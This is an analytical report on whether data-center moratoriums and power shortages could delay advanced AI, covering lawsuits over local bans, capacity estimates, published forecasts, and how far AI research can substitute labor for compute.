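Lawsuits against data-center moratoriums have had mixed results so far. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge, partly because the company had described its property interest inconsistently, but left it free to sue again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). In North Carolina, a state judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year moratorium. The county had passed the moratorium after the company spent $11 million planning a 750-megawatt project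 (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium within weeks of a suit over an $80 million project.

Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap that these suits are fairly cheap for developers to bring but costly for local governments to fight. A small town might therefore give way even if it had a good defense. Even so, Hayes (2026) reports in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* that more than 25 New Jersey towns had banned data centers by August and only two had faced lawsuits.

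The lawsuits are a particular problem for people who want to use local bans to slow AI. The law firm Vorys, which represents the developer in the Urbana case, argues that a moratorium is easier to challenge if it responds to political pressure or treats data centers differently from similar buildings without good reason. A town can defend a ban with measurements of noise or water use, but it would probably have more trouble defending one as protection against superintelligence.

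### How much capacity opponents have stopped

The national counts of blocked projects give their value in dollars, not their power demand in gigawatts. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. It counted 45 worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. Together these figures come to about $262 billion over nine months, though the third-quarter figure may use a different definition. Goldman Sachs's count of 76 projects between January and October, cited earlier, was lower than Data Center Watch's two quarterly counts combined.

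How many gigawatts $262 billion represents depends on whether the announced values include chips. At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt with chips, it would pay for 7.5 GW. At about $9 billion per gigawatt for the buildings alone, the figure Epoch AI used in its study of distributed training, it would pay for 29 GW. The average project in the first half of the year was worth $1.65 billion, which would buy only 47 megawatts with chips or about 180 megawatts without them. Developers usually plan AI sites larger than 47 megawatts, so the total is probably closer to 29 GW.

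Many of these projects would have failed anyway. Developers withdraw 72 percent of grid connection requests. If these projects would have failed at the same rate, opponents stopped or delayed between 2 and 8 GW over nine months that would otherwise have gone ahead, or about 3 to 11 GW a year.

A project blocked in 2026 would probably have opened around 2028, when Goldman thinks American data centers could add 52 GW. Opponents would therefore be removing 5 to 21 percent of that year's new capacity. The estimates for 2026 are lower. SemiAnalysis expects data centers to add 21 GW, and Horton cites a Bloomberg figure of 12 GW of large campuses planned for the year, only a third of which were under construction.

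If the whole world lost that share of its new AI power every year and nobody replaced it, power would grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.8 a year instead of almost 1.9. A tenfold increase in compute would take one to four months longer than the 2.4 years it takes on the present trend. This probably overstates the delay, because opposition in the United States doesn't affect other countries and developers can move blocked projects.

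| Action | Likely effect on power for AI | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Local opposition in 2026 | 5–21% less new American capacity around 2028, before any projects move | late power at the affected sites, slightly slower growth nationally |
| Texas pause | permits stopped for eight weeks, grid studies for several months | late power, but by months |
| New York moratorium | large projects wait up to a year or longer | late power |
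| Federal bill, if it passed | no new or upgraded American AI data centers | fixed ceiling, or stricter |

The effect could be larger than this estimate if opposition keeps growing. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833. However, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that the dollar value of blocked projects fell after the first quarter and that total investment in data centers kept rising.

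### How developers could get around a moratorium

A developer that can't build in one state can try another. New York had nearly 12 GW of data center requests in its grid queue in May 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters. Texas was considering 474 GW of requests in August, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). Even if most of those requests are speculative, Texas could absorb everything New York turned away.

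Moving is also cheap early in a project. The $11 million spent in Chatham County is tiny compared with the billions a 750-megawatt data center costs. The developer mainly loses time, since it needs new land, permits and power. Finding a place that will accept a data center is getting harder, because some governments now restrict them before anyone proposes one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

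Developers can avoid a freeze on grid connections by generating their own power. The American College of Environmental Lawyers describes a planned private grid near Amarillo, Texas, that could reach almost 17 GW and would never enter the state's grid queue. Abbott's first order covered only the grid, but his second also stopped environmental permits. That could hold up private gas plants, because gas turbines need air permits. One of the first permits Texas issued after the freeze was for a gas plant of about 750 MW to serve a SpaceX data center. A moratorium meant to slow AI would therefore need to cover environmental permits as well as grid connections.

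State and local moratoriums would hurt the largest developers least because they leave existing sites running. A one-gigawatt site is large enough to train the next leading models, so companies that have one could keep training frontier models while smaller rivals waited for their first large data center. The moratoriums would probably do more to limit how widely companies can deploy AI than to stop the next few leading models.

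### The choice for people worried about AI

Many prominent AI researchers and executives have supported slowing down AI, but on different terms from the Sanders bill. The bill's findings cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a later call from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. The bill quotes no one asking for a ban on building data centers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would support slowing down only if other countries did too.

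People who want AI slowed could still gain from joining the opposition to data centers, which has won dozens of votes while bills to regulate AI have stalled. Blocked developers might also accept safety duties in return for permission to build, which would strengthen the kind of bargain described in the previous section. The Sanders bill would make federal approval of AI products one condition for new construction.

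But the bill ties that approval to union jobs, climate protection and the sharing of AI's wealth. Companies and legislators willing to accept safety testing might reject the other conditions, and the whole bill could fail. A construction ban also doesn't regulate training at existing sites. If developers kept buying chips during the ban, lifting it could release a compute overhang, and researchers might not use the delay to make AI safer.

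Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies competition with China at the American Enterprise Institute, told the newsletter Faster, Please! that people are right to worry that America could lose its lead by slowing down. One of the futures Horton considers is a global agreement to slow AI training, which could reduce that worry. Local bans are a poor substitute because they don't limit other countries or provide a way to verify what anyone is training.

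An alliance with local opponents could also damage the credibility of warnings about AI. Faster, Please! accuses anti-AI activists of spreading falsehoods about data centers. Safety advocates who repeated weak claims about water or electricity bills might find it harder to persuade officials of less familiar dangers. Faster, Please! also predicts that public alarm may fade if AI doesn't cause mass unemployment. It expects opposition to raise costs and delay construction, but not to stop it while investors expect large returns.

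The alliance might not last, either, because developers could meet some opponents' demands without making their models any safer. New York's order calls for guidance on how communities can get data center projects to fund infrastructure, training and cheaper energy. Compensation won't satisfy everyone. After residents shouted down a project in Andover Township, New Jersey, the mayor told Hayes that "all the money in the world" wasn't worth the division it caused. But Hinojosa has said she doesn't hate data centers, only how they take advantage of Texas. She wants developers to use union labor, give up subsidies and secret agreements, protect households from higher bills, and give communities a say in where they build.

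## Whether power runs short before advanced AI arrives: what the forecasts assume

Offering developers power in exchange for safety obligations, or denying them power, can delay advanced AI only if they still need that power when the policy takes effect. If AI becomes able to do its own research in 2027 and electricity runs short in 2029, the shortage comes too late to delay that milestone. If electricity runs short first, the multi-year delays calculated earlier could apply.

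### Why the order matters

Under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute. As long as people still do most of the research, the delay from a lasting shortage is:

*delay = years of normal progress still needed × (ln 2.6 ÷ ln g − 1)*

Here 2.6 is the present yearly growth in compute, and *g* is the growth during the shortage. Under a fixed ceiling, each year of normal progress still needed when the shortage starts takes an extra 1.8 years. If power instead grows more slowly, each takes an extra 0.6 years. If power arrives two years late, the total delay is at most 1.3 years.

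A shortage also takes time to have much effect, because developers keep the compute they already have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, consider a much more abrupt cut. They estimate that the intelligence explosion would come about a year later if companies limited research on AI capabilities to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on that research, so the limit would immediately remove about three quarters of the research compute. If a fixed power ceiling began on the same day instead, the company's compute would not fall that far below the present trend until spring 2029. A ceiling that began a few months before AI automated its own research would therefore hardly delay that automation.

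Compute would still matter after AI has fully automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates this period, including how well AI chooses and interprets experiments, which the project calls research taste. If only research taste kept improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the last in the median case. The doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations. In some of the others, research stopped accelerating until developers had more compute. A power shortage after automation could therefore lengthen the takeoff considerably.

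Automation is also gradual. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A shortage that began in 2027 would therefore affect research that AI was already speeding up, and the formula would probably overstate the delay.

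### How published forecasts treat power

In some forecasts, the supply of electricity can limit AI growth. Others project how fast AI will grow and then calculate how much electricity it would need. The rest project compute and mention electricity, if at all, as one reason its growth might slow.

| Forecast | Published | Projected power | Expected to bind first | Can power slow the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
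| Epoch AI, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* | 2024 | about 8 GW for the largest training run in 2030 (range 2–45 GW) | power, then chips | yes |
| Dean, for *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 62 GW worldwide at the end of 2027 | chip packaging and memory | no |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | August 2025 | 4–16 GW for the largest training run, over 100 GW worldwide in 2030 | not modeled in detail | no |
| CSIS, *The AI Power Surge* | 2025 | up to 83.7 GW added in the United States by 2030 | power | no, but power is the main obstacle |
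| AI Futures Project | 2025–2026 | gives compute instead | several limits, including energy | only through the compute it assumes |
| Epoch AI's GATE | 2025 | gives compute instead | compute in general | only through compute |

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI started from the growth that utilities and analysts were planning for. It expected American data centers to grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW of that going to AI. If the largest company got a third of the 30 GW and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. Epoch compared this limit with limits from chip production, training data and the time signals take to pass through the chips. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first obstacle to anything larger.

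Dean's *AI 2027* compute forecast estimates power demand from chip production. It projects that capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory will double each year, but that harder manufacturing will cut output by a factor of 1.2, so chip production will grow about 1.65 times a year. Better chip designs contribute another factor of 1.35, bringing compute growth to 2.25 times a year. Multiplying the number of chips by the watts each one needs gives an estimate of 50 GW for the United States in 2027, or about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. The calculation does not reduce the number of chips if less power is available.

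EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with Epoch AI, takes the growth of training compute as given:

*growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in training time)*

Training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year. If efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year and training runs get 10 to 20 percent longer each year, the power needed for the largest run grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. Starting from 100 to 150 MW in 2025, the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028. Epoch AI acknowledges that the forecast does not cover supply limits in detail, and that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

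CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* uses a similar method but reaches a less reassuring conclusion. It bases its growth scenarios on how quickly earlier technologies spread. In the fastest scenario, spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. CSIS expects American capital markets to be able to fund that, and better technology to overcome chip shortages, but it compares the extra electricity demand to adding another Texas to the grid.

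In its model, the AI Futures Project lists energy, along with chip production, investment and recruiting, as reasons growth might slow. All four affect the forecasts through the growth in compute and staff that the forecasters assume. When the project lowered that assumed growth in December 2025, its forecast date for AI matching an elite team of coders became about a year later. The project had not updated these inputs again by August 2026, and one of its forecasters had since come to expect more spending on AI. The August update also clarifies that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A delay caused by a worldwide turbine shortage would therefore count against the forecasts in principle, but a delay caused by a moratorium on data centers would not.

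GATE is Epoch AI's model of how automation affects AI research and the economy. As the AI Futures Project describes it, GATE estimates how much training compute AGI would need, divides software and hardware research into tasks, and calculates how much sooner AGI arrives as AI takes over more of them. Its median settings give AGI in 2034. An electricity shortage could delay that date only by reducing compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the Forethought paper cited earlier, also extrapolates trends. Its ninefold yearly gain from software would depend on power only if research needed more compute.

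### What happened to the 2025 forecasts

Dean's projection for the end of 2025 was 15 GW worldwide. Epoch AI later estimated that the chips sold by then would need about 30 GW. The number of chips explains little of the gap. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI counted about 20 million, using almost the same measure of performance. The power per H100-equivalent explains the rest:

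*30 ÷ 15 = (20 ÷ 18) × (1,500 watts ÷ 833 watts) ≈ 1.1 × 1.8*

Newer chips need less power for the same work, so both averages are lower than the figure for an actual H100. For that chip, Dean allows 1,000 watts including cooling and other equipment, while Epoch AI allows 1,750. This ratio of 1.75 accounts for almost all of the difference in power per chip. Both figures are meant to cover a data center's peak demand, so the disagreement is about how much power the other equipment uses. EPRI's figures for xAI's first Memphis site help to settle it. They give a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts for at least 100,000 H100s, or no more than 1,500 watts each. At 1,500 watts per H100, Dean's forecast would have been 22 GW and Epoch AI's estimate 26 GW.

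Definitions matter when comparing either number with actual use, because not every chip sold was running. The 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were running would have needed 15 to 21 GW at the Memphis rate. Dean's 15 GW may therefore be close to what AI data centers could draw at the time, but only because the forecast counted chips that nobody had installed yet and assumed too little power for each one. According to Epoch AI, AI was using tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak of about 31 GW. Dean had projected 29 GW for the end of that year.

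The error matters more for 2027. At 1,500 to 1,750 watts per H100, the same chips would need 93 to 109 GW worldwide instead of 62. The American share would rise from 50 GW to 75–88 GW, around the top of the range Epoch AI expects for 2030. The chips seem to be arriving on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found compute growth mostly on pace with the scenario, except possibly for the largest training run. They guessed, but were very unsure, that nobody had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

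Epoch AI and EPRI also started from too low a figure. They put American AI data centers at 5 GW in August 2025 and assumed these were half of the world's total, which implies 10 GW worldwide. The lowest figure above for chips running four months later is 15 GW. If power demand kept growing 1.9-fold a year from 30 GW, it would pass 100 GW in late 2027, about two years ahead of their forecast. Their forecast for single sites has held up better, since Colossus 2 already has more than 1 GW of computing equipment. It is unknown whether any company has used a whole site of that size for one training run.

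Epoch AI's 2024 study was the first of these forecasts to prove too low. It estimated that 30 GW would be available for AI in the United States in 2030. If the country has between half and three quarters of the world's AI chips, its AI demand reached that level sometime between mid-2026 and early 2027. The study assumed that data centers would grow roughly as fast as utilities planned, but it also noted that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more power within three to five years. xAI and others then added power faster than that by using small gas turbines. The study may still be right that power will limit AI before chips do, but the limit is higher than it expected.

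### When power might run short

The table compares the new power AI would need on the present trend with forecasts of what American data centers will add. It again uses an American share of half to three quarters.

| Year | New AI power needed worldwide | American share | Forecast American additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 GW | 14–20 GW | 21 GW (SemiAnalysis) |
| 2027 | 51 GW | 26–38 GW | no figure |
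| 2028 | 98 GW | 49–73 GW | 52 GW (Goldman Sachs) |
| 2030 | 352 GW | 176–264 GW | 84 GW (SemiAnalysis) |

Supply roughly keeps up in 2026, starts to fall behind in 2028 and covers less than half of the need by 2030. The forecast additions also include data centers that don't run AI, so the shortfall could come sooner. Other forecasts put it later. The consultancy Gartner suggests that access to power, not chips, could be the limit by 2030, according to Amir (2026), *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*. Horton is mainly concerned with the 2030s.

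But companies might run out of money before they run out of power. At Bernstein's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, the sites the trend requires in 2028 would cost $3.4 trillion, more than three times what companies were spending in 2026. Investors may refuse to pay that much at once, as Epoch AI's lead-time forecast assumes.

Chip factories could also become the limit. Dean expects a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to slow the growth of chip production after 2027 from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25. With better chip designs, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, but the power it uses would grow by only about 1.2. Starting from 108 GW at the end of 2027, AI would need little more than 20 GW of new power worldwide in 2028. American data centers alone could probably add that much, and power would never become the tightest limit.

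The date of a slowdown matters more for AI timelines than its cause. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the scaling of the previous six years or so would take 20 to 25 years. Natural text for training would run out around when the slowdown begins. If AI had not reached the crucial thresholds by then, reaching them could take decades.

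### Setting those dates beside forecasts of advanced AI

Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent.

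Since 2001, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 (AI Futures Project). *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports a slightly higher provisional estimate. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and adds that there are many skeptics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

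The forecasters are predicting different things, so their dates are only roughly comparable. The table applies the formula to each date as if it marked the end of human-led research. The first number in each cell is the delay if power grows more slowly, and the second is the delay if power has a fixed ceiling.

| Date without a shortage | Forecast near that date | Shortage from the start of 2028 | Shortage from the start of 2030 |
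|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, Legg | none | none |
| End of 2028 | Hassabis, early end | 0.6 or 1.8 years | none |
| End of 2029 | Hassabis, late end; Patel | 1.2 or 3.7 years | none |
| Start of 2034 | GATE | 3.6 or 11 years | 2.4 or 7.4 years |
| Start of 2040 | Erdil | 7 or 22 years | 6 or 18 years |

The longest delays are the least believable. A fixed ceiling would delay Erdil's date by 22 years only if it lasted for decades, and turbine makers are already adding capacity for the early 2030s. Long forecasts may also already assume slower growth in compute, in which case adding the full delay would count the slowdown twice.

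If power for AI instead stopped growing at the start of 2028 and the old trend resumed five years later, compute would fall about 3.2 years behind its old trend. Any milestone due in 2030 or later would be delayed by the same amount. Someone who expected AGI at the start of 2030 would then expect it in early 2033, so the wait from the start of the shortage would grow from two years to about five. For someone who expected AGI in 2040, the same delay would lengthen the wait by only about a quarter.

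A power shortage would therefore have the greatest relative effect on AI expected soon after the shortage begins, around 2029 to the early 2030s. It could hardly change the date if AI automates its own research in 2027, but few forecasters are certain that will happen. Lifland and colleagues' own estimate leaves a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives in 2028 or later, when a shortage might already have begun.

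## How far AI research depends on more computing hardware

The delays calculated above are based on the assumption that AI research slows down when computing does. But if AI systems made a company's research labor abundant while its compute for experiments stayed fixed, algorithmic progress could speed up, hold steady or stall, depending on how well the extra labor made up for experiments the company couldn't run.

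### Replacing experiments with thought

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A bakery can replace some of its bakers with machines, so σ is high for that pair, but it can't replace flour with bakers, so σ there is close to zero. In AI research, σ is the percentage by which a company minimizing its costs would raise its compute per researcher if wages rose 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, a shortage of either one eventually holds back research, however much a company has of the other.

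The usual formula assumes that σ stays constant. If today's labor *L* and compute *K* both equal 1 and matter equally, then:

*research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

Suppose labor rises a hundredfold and compute doesn't change. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and research effort rises to 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100), or 1.98 times today's level, which is slightly less than double. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K × L*, and effort rises tenfold. The table gives research effort as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed.

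| Elasticity, σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

New ideas also get harder to find, so if σ is zero, as in the forecasts of Whitfill and colleagues, progress starts at its old pace and then fades. If σ is between zero and 1, progress speeds up at first and fades later. Whitfill and Wu work out what it would take for progress to keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, *r*, the measure of returns to research introduced earlier, has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs matter equally, *r* has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, new ideas would have to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

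AI systems that do research also need compute to run, and a limit on electricity would limit the total compute available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats training, experiments and running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments, but acknowledges that a lack of it could slow progress.

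### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company should buy more compute per employee, and the size of its response reveals σ:

*ln (research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln (wage ÷ price of compute)*

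Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these tests than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research compute by the compute used for training. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies didn't shift their spending toward staff, probably because staff are a poor substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically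 indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu knew only that OpenAI had reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments. Once the calculation accounts for training compute, the only remaining variation is in headcount, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff.

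Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different samples and methods. The second estimate stayed near or below zero. The first was usually above 2, but fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different measure of compute prices. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, although values above 1 indicate substitutes and 0.89 indicates complements. Data on four companies' purchases can't establish which version is right.

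### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Before that study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI noted that σ is about 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson, replying in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was unsure how Epoch AI had reached the tenfold figure.

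The research equation used earlier gives a similar result. Progress falls back to its original pace when the growing difficulty of new ideas has canceled the extra effort:

*software improvement by then = (limit on research effort)^r*

With a limit of 5.7 and an *r* of 1.2, software would improve about eightfold before the pace fell back, which is less than two years of progress at the present rate of threefold a year. With a σ of 0.83, the limit is 32 and software would improve 64-fold, which is almost four years of progress at that rate. Strong dependence on compute would therefore still allow a short burst of progress.

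Davidson doubts that the industrial estimates apply. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Their median guess was six times.

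Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize to use whatever they have most of. A factory might take years to do this, but fast-thinking AI systems might redesign their research in weeks. They could improve every part of the software, choose experiments more carefully and end unpromising ones early. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labor doing all this would speed up progress less than tenfold.

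Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given ability. The limit would then rise as software improved, and the eightfold calculation would be too pessimistic. But this helps only if researchers can keep learning from models of that ability as the best models improve. If they need tests close to the frontier, the gain disappears, because the ability of frontier models rises by the same factor.

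Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible than a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. However, growth in research staff might have hidden some of the effect of this decline. Someone who thinks compute is a bottleneck could also argue that experiments have only recently become the scarcer input.

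The historical record is some evidence against the claim that raw compute is a bottleneck. Compute has grown much faster than research staff, so if the two were strong complements, companies should by now have more compute than their researchers can use, but researchers keep asking for more. This objection doesn't apply to the claim that frontier-sized experiments are the bottleneck, because the supply of those experiments hasn't grown in the same way.

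Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and that in this range the hardware limit would matter little until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. The table shows a gap sooner, since a hundredfold increase in labor multiplies effort by 6 if σ is 0.83 and by 10 if it is 1. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That would require much more than the acceleration to which Davidson and colleagues gave even odds.

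### Whether the best ideas need large experiments

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, reports evidence that small experiments often don't show which ideas will work at full scale. If they reliably did, a fixed stock of chips could support a great deal of research. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed the development of several families of language models and sorted their improvements into compute-independent advances, which help models of every size, and compute-dependent advances, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them.

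The team then added some of the techniques to a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. For each technique, they estimated how much more compute the unmodified model would need to predict text equally well. Three compute-independent techniques together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Drawing on the literature, Josephson estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Josephson also estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain.

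That share depends heavily on the transformer, because nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer itself or designs derived from it. The team also tested models at only one small size and relied on published work for larger sizes.

Researchers can discover some ideas at small scale even though the benefits depend on large scale. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. In 2019 its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, and its value became clear only when models grew. Researchers with little compute could therefore have had the idea but might have had no reason to pursue it.

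DeepSeek's V3 model shows how much a company can do with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques were compute-dependent. DeepSeek could use them with about a tenth of Meta's chip-hours, but that was still far more compute than a small research group has.

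Josephson replies to Davidson that leading companies' "small" experiments are now large by any older standard. Tests on dozens or hundreds of H100s may be big enough to reveal gains that depend on compute, without a full frontier run. If so, a power ceiling would still allow plenty of research. A one-gigawatt site, with about 570,000 H100s, could run 5,700 experiments of 100 chips each at once. The ceiling would slow discovery much more if researchers could see the value of the next important ideas only in runs that used most of the site.

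Josephson's study also leaves out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning sped up progress in 2024 and 2025 without compute growing any faster. Time horizons doubled about every three and a half months instead of seven. After two years at that pace, they would be about ten times longer than on the old trend. This is evidence that one good idea can substitute for a lot of training compute. But companies found and developed the idea while their compute was still growing three- to fourfold a year, so the speedup doesn't show what they would have found with a fixed supply.

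### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic offers a more direct test because its own AI does much of its research. The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up mentioned earlier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

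METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

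*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's conclusions favor the view that labor can replace compute, but outsiders can't fully check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

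Training compute is also only part of the hardware that research uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

*software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If AI multiplied labor by some factor and Anthropic raised research compute by the same factor, labor would get 55 percent of the credit and compute 45 percent. AI's share of the whole acceleration would then fall from METR's 80 percent to about 44 percent. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Buying it or taking it from customers would have been expensive, so the real increase may have been smaller.

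In the same model, if AI made labor ten times as productive and research compute grew to match, software progress would also be ten times as fast. If a power shortage kept research compute from growing, the same productivity gain would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to calculate how much labor AI must have added. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling the rate of capability progress would require software progress to be roughly two to three times as fast. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor must increase by the square of that speed-up, which is a factor of four to nine. Cotra's final estimate is a factor of about ten, because ideas have since become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve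 times from internal models.

A twelvefold rise in labor is too small to settle the value of σ. With no extra experimental compute, it would multiply research effort by 1.8 if σ were 0.5, by 2.6 if σ were 0.71 and by 3.5 if σ were 1. Given the uncertainty in METR's estimate, Anthropic's record could fit any of these values. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with labor, even a σ of zero would fit.

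OpenAI's figures also don't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of its coding agent. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, but OpenAI said that its researchers were using the agent more and also had more compute.

### A test of AI as an inventor

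AI can speed up human researchers without being able to replace them. To test whether AI can replace them, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper and had no internet access. Each got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 chip-hours, or about four months on one chip.

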